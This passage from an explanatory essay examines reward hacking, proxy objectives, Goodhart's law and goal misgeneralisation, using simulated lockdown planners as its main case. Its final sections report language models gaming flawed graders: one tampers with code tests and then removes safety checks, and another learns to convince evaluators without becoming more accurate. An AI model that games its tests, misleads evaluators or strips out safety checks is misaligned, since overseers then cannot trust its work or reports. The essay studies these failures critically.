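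The theorem also assumes that more of a named good always raises the score, but in Kompella and colleagues' objective, spare hospital beds stop raising the score once there are enough of them. Keeping the school closed then gains the planner nothing, while reopening it improves the score through the restriction term. Capping a term in this way limits how much the planner will sacrifice other goods to improve it.

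Finally, the model lets the system reach any combination of goods that resources allow, but the simulated planner cannot trade away schooling one lesson at a time. The worst it can do is keep the school shut for all 120 days, which is a bad but limited harm, so the theorem's strongest conclusion, that value can fall arbitrarily low, does not literally apply. The planner is still pushed to give up whatever its formula leaves out, at least when doing so helps the hospital.

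### Unhackable proxies

The theorem covers objectives that leave out things people value. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask more generally whether any proxy can be safe no matter how a system searches. They call a proxy *unhackable* if no decision rule scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true objective.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because whenever the robot scores higher, at least as many rooms are clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer two clean rooms. In this example, leaving things out is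 safe only if together they matter no more than any single thing the proxy includes. A lockdown formula that omits schooling, family visits and trust would probably not meet this condition.

Even this limited safety disappears when decision rules can involve chance. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can use any decision rule at all, including random ones, then a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all rules exactly as the true objective does. (The only exceptions are trivial, such as a proxy that gives every rule the same score.)

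Suppose the council's planner gives closing the bars and closing the schools the same proxy score, but residents much prefer closing the bars. Now change the rule "close the schools" so that one time in a hundred the planner does something else that scores better. The changed rule outscores closing the bars, even though it still closes the schools 99 times out of 100. (If nothing scores better, changing "close the bars" so that it scores slightly worse has the same effect.) An unhackable proxy therefore can't give equal scores to rules that people value differently, and leaving out a term usually creates such ties.

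Skalse and colleagues show that the problem remains even if we consider only decision rules that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only rules with almost no randomness, because both restrictions still allow small changes like the one above.

Restricting the system to a finite list of rules helps. If at least two rules on the list lead to different behaviour, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs meaningfully from the true objective. Suppose the council allows only three plans, and residents rank closing the bars first, closing the schools second and doing nothing last. A proxy that scores the two closures equally and doing nothing lower might lead the software to pick the second-best plan, but it will never rank a worse plan above a better one.

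The theorem shows only that a safe proxy exists. The council still has to find one, and would need to know the residents' ranking to check that it had. The list may also be very long. For example, the planner in PandemicSimulator has more than 10⁵⁰ possible schedules for a single training episode.

The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. One badly ranked pair is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if no training method would ever find it. Some badly ranked pairs are also harmless. A dishwashing robot could solve climate change and score badly for leaving the dishes dirty, but there is no practical risk that training will lead it to do this. Whether a proxy is hackable is therefore a poor guide to how likely a system is to hack it.

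### Proxies that worked in the past

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from how people choose proxies in practice. Designers usually pick a measure that correlates with their goal under the ordinary behaviour they have in mind. For traffic, average speed is a natural choice because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally.

The paper's definition uses a *base decision rule*, an ordinary, already accepted way of acting. A *correlated proxy* has a positive correlation, r, with the true objective across the situations and actions that the base rule produces. The proxy is hackable if a decision rule that maximises it leaves people worse off, by the true objective, than the base rule does.

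In the traffic simulator, self-driving cars trained to raise average speed blocked the on-ramps to a highway. Traffic on the highway moved freely, while the cars stuck behind them on the ramps waited indefinitely. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in the lockdown simulator, where a proxy that left out political cost correlated with the fuller score until a planner optimised the proxy.

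This definition usefully excludes proxies that nobody would choose, such as the true objective with a minus sign in front. It also sets a standard for failure, since a mediocre result counts as reward hacking only if people would have been better off with the old way of doing things. Laidlaw and colleagues dismiss unhackability as too restrictive, arguing that an unhackable proxy has to be equivalent to the true reward. Their argument leaves out the result for finite lists, but they are right that designers can rarely hope to achieve unhackability.

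A strong correlation between the proxy and the true reward gives little protection because it is an average over what the base rule does, weighted by frequency. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) points out that the correlation places no limit on how low the true reward can be in situations the base rule never reaches.

Situations that the base rule rarely reaches are almost as unconstrained. Suppose a proxy matches the true objective except on one kind of day, which occurs once in 10,000 days and is 20 standard deviations worse than its proxy score. The correlation over all days is still 0.98. (The error has a variance of 0.0001 × 20² = 0.04, and 1/√1.04 ≈ 0.98.) If these days score even slightly better than others on the proxy, a planner that can cause them may produce almost nothing else.

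The talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024) describes two ways training data could mislead an AI system into pursuing the wrong goals. Some things, such as persuasion, are good in small amounts and bad in large ones, but the data may contain only small amounts. Other things never appear in the data, so the system cannot learn that they are bad.

A formula based on past lockdowns could be unreliable for policies that no government in the data had tried. Records of two-week school closures might show that they went with better outcomes, but a formula based on those records would have no basis for estimating the effect of a fortieth week. Similarly, if no government in the data had banned all visits to nursing homes, the data would contain nothing about how a ban affects residents.

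### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, remarked that statistical regularities tend to collapse when authorities rely on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her wording is too strong as a universal law.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat a measure as the true goal plus an error, and ask what happens when somebody keeps only the highest-scoring options. The answer depends on how common very large errors are. If the true values and the errors are independent and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), very large errors are extremely rare. If the correlation between the measure and the true value is 0.9, each extra point on the measure comes with about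 0.81 extra points of true value on average, however selective the search is. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case *benign*. As the selection becomes stricter, the correlation among the chosen options falls to zero, but their true value keeps rising.

If the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not negligible, the highest scores may come mainly from errors. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation stays useful when the goal has the heavier tail, but becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's.

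El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors is that, with a correlation of r, keeping a smaller share of the options than √(1/r² − 1) can be counterproductive. That limit is roughly the top half for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% for 0.99. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995, and a planner that picks one schedule out of 10⁵⁰ is far more selective than that.

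The damage depends on which options have the largest errors. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases, the errors are unrelated to the true value, and extreme selection does no better than choosing at random. But if the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors, the outcome can be arbitrarily bad. Omitted harms are worrying for a similar reason. If a formula is correct except that it leaves out lost schooling, it overrates each plan by the harm that lost schooling does, so it most overrates the plans where that harm is greatest.

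El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. Across 100,000 possible settings, the proxy and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the setting with the best proxy score achieved only 986 on the true goal, less than 2% of the highest score, 56,539. Because the designers' mistake about addictiveness was factual, the danger isn't limited to objectives that leave out human values.

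They caution that such a simple simulation is not compelling evidence about real systems. They suspect that heavy tails arise when an algorithm changes the people or conditions it will later face. A lockdown planner does this, because today's restrictions affect next week's infections, but this doesn't prove that its errors are heavy-tailed.

### When a partial objective does no harm

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how often optimising a proxy backfires. They generated small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees, and trained systems on proxies with increasing optimisation pressure. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward ended up below its earlier peak. The proxies were blends of the true reward and another randomly generated one, and a health ministry's formula is likely to go wrong in less random ways, so the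 figure doesn't estimate how often objectives written by people would backfire.

The result has a geometric explanation. Each decision rule is a point in a many-sided solid, and the point's position represents how often the rule takes each action in each situation. The proxy and the true objective each correspond to a direction. If the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, a search that starts inside the solid and follows the proxy will at first improve the true objective too. When the search reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and move along that face, and the new direction may make the true objective worse. This is less likely when the angle between the proxy and the true objective is small.

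Stopping the search early enough prevents the decline. But Karwowski and colleagues' method for stopping early has to prevent it for every possible true objective within a given angle of the proxy, so it often stops too soon. On average, it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

A partial objective is also safe if the system cannot affect what the objective leaves out. If a law keeps schools open, a planner whose objective omits schooling cannot close them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that when the omitted goods stay fixed and the proxy values the rest correctly, every gain in the proxy is a real gain. They add that it is difficult to stop a system from affecting a large and partly unknown set of things.

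The damage also depends on which goods the council names. At the original split of 20/60/20, an extra unit of effort adds about 0.11 to true value if it goes to health or trust, and about 0.06 if it goes to the economy. A council that can name only two goods should therefore name health and trust, even though all three goods count equally in the residents' formula. As the software moves effort from the economy to health and trust in equal shares, true value rises from 16.7 to a maximum of 17.3, when each good has about 33 units. If the software continues, it ends at 50/0/50, with a true value of 14.1.

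Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this. If the objective includes the goods that people value most at the margin, and the system gives up other goods only when this helps the included ones, small enough steps will make people better off. How far the system can safely go depends on where it starts. In the council's case, somebody has to notice when the economy has become the scarce good. The proxy score will not show this, because it keeps rising all the way to 50/0/50.

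## The lockdown experiments: what happened when political cost was left out

Pan and colleagues used PandemicSimulator, the simulated town whose reward formula appears above, to test the effect of leaving a term out of the score. They wrote one score that covered health, the economy and political cost, and a second that omitted political cost. They trained planners on the second score, the proxy, and checked how well each one did on the first. The first score stood in for the true objective, although the researchers had chosen that one too.

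The team took the town's share of adults, number of hospitals, infection rate and testing rate from data on Austin, Texas. As before, the planner decided each day whether to change the stage.

### The two scores

Pan and colleagues describe the scores in words. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, give the formulas:

proxy = −10 × critical − 0.1 × (stage/4)^1.5 − 0.02 × |stage today − stage yesterday|

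fuller score = proxy − political cost

Here "critical" is the share of the population in critical condition. The second and third terms are the same as in the simulator's original reward, but the health term differs in counting every critically ill person, even while the hospital has room. In a town of 1,000 people, each critically ill person lowers the reward by 0.01 a day, so a day at the strictest stage lowers it as much as ten critically ill people do.

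The political cost applies only when the planner raises the stage and fewer than 0.5% of people were infected, critically ill or dead the day before. If x is the share of people who were in any of those conditions, the cost is 10 × ((0.005 − x)/0.005)². For example, if two people in the town of 1,000 were infected the day before, x = 0.002 and the political cost of raising the stage is 10 × (0.003/0.005)² = 3.6.

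| Infected, critical or dead the day before (of 1,000) | Political cost of going up one stage | Days at the strictest stage that cost as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 6.4 | 64 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 36 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 16 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 5 or more | 0 | 0 |

These penalties are very large. Going up one stage when nobody is ill subtracts 10 points, the same amount the health term would subtract if the entire town were critically ill for a day.

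The political cost term also has some odd features. It adds no penalty for keeping restrictions in place, so a planner could lock the town down with five people infected and keep it locked down for months after the virus had gone without incurring any political cost. The count also includes the dead, so the political cost can never apply again once five people in the town have died.

### Larger networks did worse

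Each planner uses two neural networks of equal size, one to choose actions and one to estimate future reward. Pan and colleagues changed the networks' width and depth to vary *optimisation pressure*, meaning how thoroughly a system can search for high-scoring behaviour. Their largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as their smallest, depending on the simulator.

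In the lockdown simulator, larger networks scored higher on the proxy and lower on the fuller score. The fuller score fell suddenly at a certain network size, where the planner's behaviour also changed. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition, a physics term for changes like water freezing. The larger planner tightened restrictions much earlier in the epidemic than the smaller one, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It did well on health and the economy but lost points on the fuller score for tightening restrictions when there was little visible illness.

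Part of the suddenness may come from the formula. It deducts nothing for political cost when a planner acts with five people ill, but 6.4 points for every stage the planner goes up when only one person is ill. Shifting the timing by a few days can therefore make the fuller score collapse. The change in behaviour was real, but a gentler penalty might have made the drop more gradual.

The second lockdown proxy kept all the terms but gave too little weight to health. With this proxy, larger networks did not do worse on the fuller score. Comparing the two lockdown proxies shows little about whether a missing term is more dangerous than a wrong weight, because the missing term, political cost, was also by far the largest in the formula. Leaving out something worth up to 100 days of lockdown is a bigger change than trimming a weight. The study's wider results do point towards missing terms being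 more dangerous. Across four simulators, three of the four proxies that used the wrong measure caused misalignment, compared with one of the four that used wrong weights.

Better information did not help either. When the simulated town tested a larger share of people at random, the planner's proxy score stayed about the same and its fuller score fell slightly. More testing reveals an outbreak sooner, so the planner could probably tighten restrictions while fewer people were ill. If the planner's problem had been a factual error, more data should have reduced it. However, the drop was small, and the result comes from only one simulator.

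Pan and colleagues also checked whether the proxy was simply a poor one. They took two versions of each planner, one from the first 1% of training and one with the best proxy score. They ran each version through 30 simulations and calculated the correlation between the proxy score and the fuller score. The correlation was lower for the trained planners but still high. Only one setting they tested, a traffic simulation in which average speed replaced commuting time, had a negative correlation.

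This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a correlation isn't affected by a loss that is the same every time. Suppose a planner tightens restrictions too early in every epidemic, and its fuller score is always 25 points below its proxy score as a result. The correlation between the two scores would still be 1, so an official who checked only the correlation would miss the loss.

### Comparison with an ordinary way of acting

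A low fuller score is hard to interpret without a comparison, which Laidlaw and colleagues supplied when they repeated the experiment. For their base decision rule, they trained a network to imitate a mixture of hand-written strategies and strategies that real governments used during the pandemic. They then trained planners that started from this rule, some on the proxy and others on the fuller score.

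| Decision rule | Fuller score (median of five runs) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Base rule | −12.26 | 0.00 |
| Trained on the proxy | −29.57 | 6.86 |
| Trained on the fuller score | −2.65 | 0.83 |

The best possible score is zero. Training on the proxy led to a penalty about 2.4 times the base rule's, while training on the fuller score led to one nearly four fifths smaller than the base rule's. So the simulator allowed much better behaviour than the base rule's, and the training method could find it when the score included political cost.

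Training ran for 260 rounds of 3,860 simulated days each, a total of about a million days, or more than 5,000 epidemics. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) cut this to 100 rounds in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* and report that planners trained on the proxy still consistently hacked it.

The repetition adds a useful baseline, but it is not independent evidence that planners in general behave this way, because all three teams used the same simulator and the same pair of scores. Laidlaw and colleagues also say they tuned the training settings partly to make sure reward hacking would occur, since they wanted to test ways of preventing it. That is sensible for a test case, but it means the figures show how badly a proxy-trained planner can do, not how often this would happen when nobody was trying to produce it.

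### What the planner did

The papers describe the planner's behaviour differently. Pan and colleagues report that the larger planner acts early and keeps average restrictions low, much as a competent public health official might. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write in their 2025 paper that the planner trained on the proxy "maintains a high lockdown level even when infection rates are low", which sounds as if its restrictions don't depend on whether there is an epidemic.

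These accounts may partly describe the same behaviour. A planner that locks down early and briefly has high restrictions and few infections at the start, and Pan and colleagues note that restrictions were high while intensive-care use was low. A planner that kept restrictions high for most of the epidemic would be a different case, but the formulas make that unlikely.

If Laidlaw and colleagues' scores are plain totals over a 192-day epidemic, the length given in the 2025 paper, then staying at stage 4 throughout would subtract 19.2 from the proxy score, at 0.1 per day. Staying at stage 3 would subtract about 12.5. The base rule's fuller score was −12.26, and its proxy score must be at least that high because the proxy leaves out one penalty. A planner that stayed at stage 3 or 4 throughout would therefore have scored worse on the proxy than the base rule it started from, which would be a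 failure of training rather than reward hacking.

The planner trained on the fuller score lost 2.65 points in total, so it lost at most 2.65 on the proxy. If the proxy-trained planner did at least as well on the proxy, no more than 2.65 of its 29.57 lost points came from illness, restrictions and changes of stage. The other 27 or so would then be political cost. Political cost is at most 10 points each time, so the planner must have raised the stage at least three times while almost nobody was ill. The 2.65-point limit also means it spent no more than 26 days at stage 4.

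These sums use medians, and the five runs varied a good deal, so some of the planners may have behaved differently. Still, they fit an early, short lockdown much better than a permanent one. (The 2026 paper by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues summarises the proxy as a formula that encourages strict restrictions even when infections are low. The formula itself penalises every stage above zero, and a longer description in the same paper correctly says that it favours keeping restrictions as low as possible.)

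### Misalignment, or good planning?

The planner trained on the proxy could beat the planner trained on the fuller score by at most 2.65 points on the proxy, where the highest possible score is zero, but it did about 27 points worse on the fuller score. If the formula is even roughly right about how much political cost matters, that loss far outweighs the gain, which is the first reason to call this misalignment. The planner made this trade because the proxy left out political cost, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem predicts for omitted goods.

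Political cost also reflects a concern that most people would recognise, as Pan and colleagues suggest that restrictions without clear signs of infection may cause public unrest. People who have to close their shops when nobody they know is ill may reasonably feel that the government owes them a better reason than a computer's forecast. Waiting might also have done little harm. If infections doubled every four days, the town would go from two infected people to five in a little over five days, and the planner could then tighten restrictions with no political cost.

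On the other reading, the larger planner had learned more about how epidemics spread. Infections grow exponentially, so a short lockdown while few people are infected can achieve as much as a long one later. Other planners scored only on health and the economy also locked down early. In *Modeling and Optimization of Epidemiological Control Policies Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024), one planner balanced the two and another favoured the economy, and both began with a ten-day lockdown. Given the choice, many residents of the simulated town would prefer a brief early lockdown to a longer one and a fuller hospital. The score that includes political cost would still mark the early lockdown down, because its political term specifically penalises acting early. The same step up in restrictions loses 3.6 points when two people are ill and none when five are.

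The weight is even harder to defend than the idea. The 2026 paper includes a plain-language version of the fuller score, which a language model wrote as a stand-in for what a careful official might ask for. In that version, the planner should be very hesitant to tighten restrictions when infections are low. Plenty of people would agree with that, but I doubt any of them would accept the weight, which makes one premature step up count as much as everyone in town being critically ill for a day.

 

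The label "true" also depends on who runs the experiment. Both teams studied a second simulator, in which a system gives insulin to a patient with diabetes. Pan and colleagues treated the cost of treatment as the true objective and health risk as the proxy, reasoning that a poorer patient may want the cheapest plan. Laidlaw and colleagues treated health as the true objective and used a proxy that put money first. Each team found that optimising its proxy damaged its true objective. Both results are sound, but they show only that the two goals conflict, not which one the patient holds. The 2026 paper likewise uses each lockdown formula in turn as the "ground truth", including the one without political cost.

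The planner was misaligned with the score that included political cost, but whether it was misaligned with the residents depends on what political cost is meant to measure.

### Is political cost a value?

Political cost could be a harm in its own right. Living under rules that seem pointless is unpleasant and can feel insulting, even if the rules later turn out to have been wise. If political cost is a harm in itself, it belongs in the objective alongside illness and lost income. Its weight should reflect how much people mind, which a survey could begin to estimate.

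It could instead be a prediction that people will not comply. If residents ignore restrictions that they see no reason for, an early lockdown will fail to stop the virus. That is a factual matter, so it belongs in the simulator. But compliance in PandemicSimulator does not depend on what the planner does, so the planner could not learn that acting too soon might backfire. If the simulated public were more realistic, even a planner trained on the proxy could score higher by waiting.

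The third possibility is that political cost measures the danger to politicians. Desierto and Koyama (2020), in *Health vs. Economy*, model leaders who need to keep a coalition together during a pandemic, when some supporters fear illness more and others fear losing income. They find that the leader's best choice follows the preferences of the smallest group in the coalition, because its members are the least loyal and the leader needs to keep them. If their model is right, a planner that minimised political cost in this sense would serve a small group of wavering supporters, and ignoring that cost might serve the public better.

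The plain-language version of the fuller score mixes these meanings. It says that tightening early "looks bad politically and socially", which sounds like advice to a minister, and that the cost "feels much higher to the population", which sounds like a harm to residents. The formula can't separate the two because it calculates political cost entirely from the number of people who are ill when the stage goes up, with no measure of opinion, compliance or votes.

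The first meaning seems the most natural for an objective meant to represent what people want, and under that meaning Pan and colleagues were right to include the term. But the size of the penalty then needs to be justified, and none of these papers does that.

### What this can tell a real government

A government could take two warnings from the experiment, whether or not it thinks this particular penalty was fair. Good results on hospitals and the economy were no evidence that the planner had respected a concern missing from its score, and a small planner's acceptable behaviour did not predict a larger one's.

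The numbers from these experiments do not apply to real pandemics. The base rule's poor score, for example, comes from a network that imitated governments' strategies in a simulated town, so it is not evidence that governments handled the pandemic badly. The planner that beat it had trained on thousands of simulated epidemics of a disease whose behaviour never changed, which is practice that governments did not have in early 2020.

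A different team might choose a different penalty. The planner for England by Iannucci and colleagues represents fatigue with a penalty that can grow with the number of consecutive days that restrictions have stayed at the same level or a stricter one. It has no extra penalty for starting early. Under this approach, a short early lockdown could score better than a long late one, and the behaviour that Pan and colleagues classed as misaligned might be the best available.

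The planner in the simulator can only change the stage. A real government that wanted to act early could also publish the forecast, explain the harm that waiting would do, compensate the shops that had to close and promise a date for review. Each of these might make an early lockdown more acceptable.

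## When a system learns a goal other than the one it was given

The lockdown planners went wrong because their reward left out political cost, but a planner can also learn the wrong goal from a reward that leaves nothing out. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. Training adjusts a network until its behaviour earns a high reward during training, and more than one goal may produce that behaviour. If the intended goal and another goal lead to the same actions throughout training, both earn the same reward, and the system may learn either. The difference shows only in a new situation where the two goals lead to different actions, and by then the system may be in use.

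*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which a system earns little reward in a new situation because it still acts capably but appears to optimise something else. A planner that began changing restrictions at random when it faced an unfamiliar disease would have lost its skill, which is a different failure. A planner with a wrongly specified objective is different too, because it keeps scoring well on the reward it was given. Goal misgeneralisation doesn't show in the training scores, but it lowers the score on the original reward in the new situation, so people can notice that something is wrong if they keep calculating that score after launch.

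Langosco and colleagues suggest two preconditions for a system to learn an unintended goal. Training has to be varied enough for the system to learn real skills instead of memorising a sequence of moves, and something other than the intended goal has to correlate with the reward during training. Both conditions are common. Which goal the system then learns depends largely on which is easier to learn.

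### The coin at the end of the level

The classic experiment uses a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only way to score. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

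The agent could have learned either to run to the right or to go to the tall wall, since both goals would explain this behaviour. To find out which it was, the team made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went straight through and kept going right. Its second network, which estimates future reward, gave the highest value to the spot just before the wall, and its estimate did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. The agent's two networks had therefore learned different goals, neither of which was the intended one.

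An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so a raw success rate can mislead. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the first agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

### How many exceptions training needs

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere.

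Other tasks need more exceptions. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the top-left corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse kept heading for the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of the training levels. A second task also needed about 10%, and a third about 1%.

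They also prove that rare exceptions in training may not be enough to correct the wrong goal. Suppose a perfect run scores 1 and a complete failure scores 0. If the cheese is away from the corner in one level out of 100, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 from its average score. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can therefore leave the wrong goal in place.

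One remedy is to add a second program that looks for levels where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score and trains the mouse on those. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this method prevents goal misgeneralisation. Their strongest practical version worked even when only one level in 100,000 was informative, but it needed the best possible score for every level. When it had to estimate those scores, it did worse than ordinary training on the most complex task.

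Training a system on a new task may not erase a goal it learned earlier. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular shape and colour. Most agents were trained in two stages, with a different target object in each. The researchers then had each agent choose between pairs of objects in a maze, including objects it had never seen. The choices were consistent enough that one score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Preferences from the first stage often persisted after the second. If AI epidemic planners behave the same way, retraining one on a new disease might not remove a goal it had learned from an earlier disease.

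It is also hard to predict which goal a system will learn. Brown and Young's agents tended to follow shape more than colour. An agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow line tended to follow colour instead, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

### A hypothetical planner that follows the hospital

Suppose the council from the earlier examples buys a new planner. Its reward counts every death, wherever it happens, and the harm done by each closure, and the residents agree with the weights. The planner sees daily hospital admissions and daily deaths. In all the outbreaks it trains on, every death happens in hospital, and deaths rise and fall with admissions. Admissions also come earlier than deaths, so a rule that responds to admissions does very well. The planner learns to tighten restrictions when admissions reach ten a week.

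Then a disease arrives that kills most of its victims at home.

| | Training diseases | New disease |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions per 1,000 infections | 50 | 5 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections | 5 | 20 |
| Weekly infections when admissions reach ten | 200 | 2,000 |
| Weekly deaths at that point | 1 | 40 |

(The figures are invented, and they ignore the delay between infection and death.) The planner now waits until 40 people a week are dying. It may then hold admissions at ten very effectively, with as few closures as possible, while 40 people continue to die each week.

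More input data would not help, because the planner already receives the death count. Ignoring that number never lowered its reward in training. The planner might have a false belief about the disease rather than a wrong goal. Its behaviour alone may not settle this, and Langosco and colleagues' definition depends only on what a system *appears* to optimise. Either way, the reward already includes deaths, so the council cannot fix the problem by adding them. It needs to train the planner on outbreaks in which people die outside hospital.

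It is unclear how many, because the 10% figure comes from mazes where each level counts about equally. An outbreak with 40 times the deaths would affect the average much more, unless the engineers had rescaled the rewards to keep training stable.

Nobody appears to have demonstrated goal misgeneralisation in an epidemic planner. A human official would probably also notice 40 deaths a week and overrule the software, at least if someone was counting deaths that happened at home.

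### Language models as advisers

An official can also ask a language model for advice. Developers train these models to predict text and then to give answers that people or automatic graders rate highly, so there is usually no reward for epidemic outcomes to inspect. The official describes the goal in ordinary words, and the trade-off between health and the economy in the model's advice depends on those words and on what the model has learned.

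In *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics*, Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan (2026) had GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, play Jennifer, the mayor of a city of one million people. Each week the model received the latest case numbers and a few memories of earlier weeks, and chose a shutdown level from 0% to 100%. An SEIR model then calculated what happened next. Jennifer's instructions were to balance health and the economy and, by default, to keep the city open unless case numbers "clearly justify" restrictions. That phrase functions like a weight in a reward formula, but it has no numerical value.

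In some runs the researchers added a paragraph explaining how infections multiply and how restrictions slow them. Adding the paragraph cut the year's cases by about a third. In a version of the city where people ignored the disease unless the government acted, averaging the decisions of ten copies of the model raised infections by about a third without the paragraph and halved them with it.

The added paragraph is almost entirely factual, but in that city it led the model to restrict business earlier and more heavily. The study measured cases and forecasting accuracy but not economic losses, so whether the residents were better off is unknown. In a second version of the city, people became more careful on their own as cases rose. There the paragraph again cut cases by about a third, but the average reduction in transmission changed little. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan attribute this to faster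 reactions, which would be an improvement in the advice and not just a choice to put health first.

The model also tended to choose lighter restrictions when it recalled weeks with higher case numbers. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan suggest that it may have come to treat high numbers as normal. If so, its trade-off between illness and business changed during the epidemic without anyone deciding that it should.

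The study ran each set-up ten times on one model, with perfect case counts. Earlier trials with GPT-4 gave inconsistent answers, and larger or newer models might behave differently. The role also stayed the same, so the results don't show whether Jennifer would have chosen differently as a hospital director or a finance minister.

*EpiWorld* (2026) describes a more constrained adviser. Its language model must follow official protocols and test its proposals in an epidemic model, and experts must approve the result. These constraints should catch some factual mistakes, but they move many of the value judgements into the protocols. If the protocols barely cover schooling, the adviser may not raise it.

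Researchers can also compare a model's choices with those of experts or real governments, as *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants* (2026) does in simulation for US states. But if the model's choices led to fewer infections, that would not show that it gives income or family visits the same weight that residents do.

### Advice that depends on whose government it is

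A model's values may also come from its developer. Anibal, Bedrick and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek for healthcare*, asked GPT-5 and two versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek whether COVID-19 measures in China and the United States had violated civil liberties. Both DeepSeek versions gave arguments on each side for the United States but only praise for China. GPT-5 gave several perspectives on each country but was much more critical of China's measures.

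The older DeepSeek model was less one-sided on other questions. It named the early handling of SARS when asked for a major public health mistake by the Chinese government. The newer version named no mistake and praised the government's record. Anibal and colleagues think the bias probably comes from the later stages of training, which DeepSeek has not documented in detail.

If that is right, this is not goal misgeneralisation, since the model may be doing what its developer wanted. It could still be misaligned with a citizen who wants to know how much freedom a lockdown would take away. But the study used only a few prompts, and most were requests to judge past events, which differs from advising a city on what to do next week.

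Anibal and colleagues also cite a simulated pandemic in which researchers asked models about mandates that would restrict people's movement according to factors such as vaccination status. Over 70% of the models recommended the mandates without conditions. To judge whether the models were unusually strict, researchers would have to ask a sample of the public or of health officials the same questions.

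There is little evidence about the advice language models give on epidemics. No study seems to compare a model's advice with what the affected public wants, or to change only the model's role and measure how the advice shifts. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan's results are good evidence that a paragraph of background can change what one small model recommends, but much weaker evidence about which values shape language models' pandemic advice in general.

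### What flawed rewards do to a language model

There is more evidence on language models trained on a flawed score. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate. A health ministry might get the same result if it trained an AI adviser on how persuasive officials found each briefing.

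In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that a simulated audience would prefer. Misleading or harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The largest rise was in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from 1.7% of posts to as much as 4.8%. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell from 7.8% to between 5.5% and 6.6%.

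These changes appeared in the kind of writing the models had trained on. More worryingly, a flawed reward in one area could change behaviour elsewhere. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) contains the best recent test of this. It compares two copies of a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family that trained on the same programming tasks. One copy had a weak grader that did not detect when the model tampered with the tests of its code. By the end of training, that copy was cheating about 80% of the time, while the copy with a strict grader almost never tried to.

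Neither copy gave any misaligned answers on the study's main test, but the cheating copy did worse on two subtler tests. It was more likely to answer confidently when a question required tools it did not have, and more likely to remove safety checks that got in the way of its assigned objective. It did not become more likely to invent facts about events after its training data ended. Because the two copies differed mainly in their graders, these results are fairly strong evidence that the flawed reward caused the worse behavior, at least in this model.

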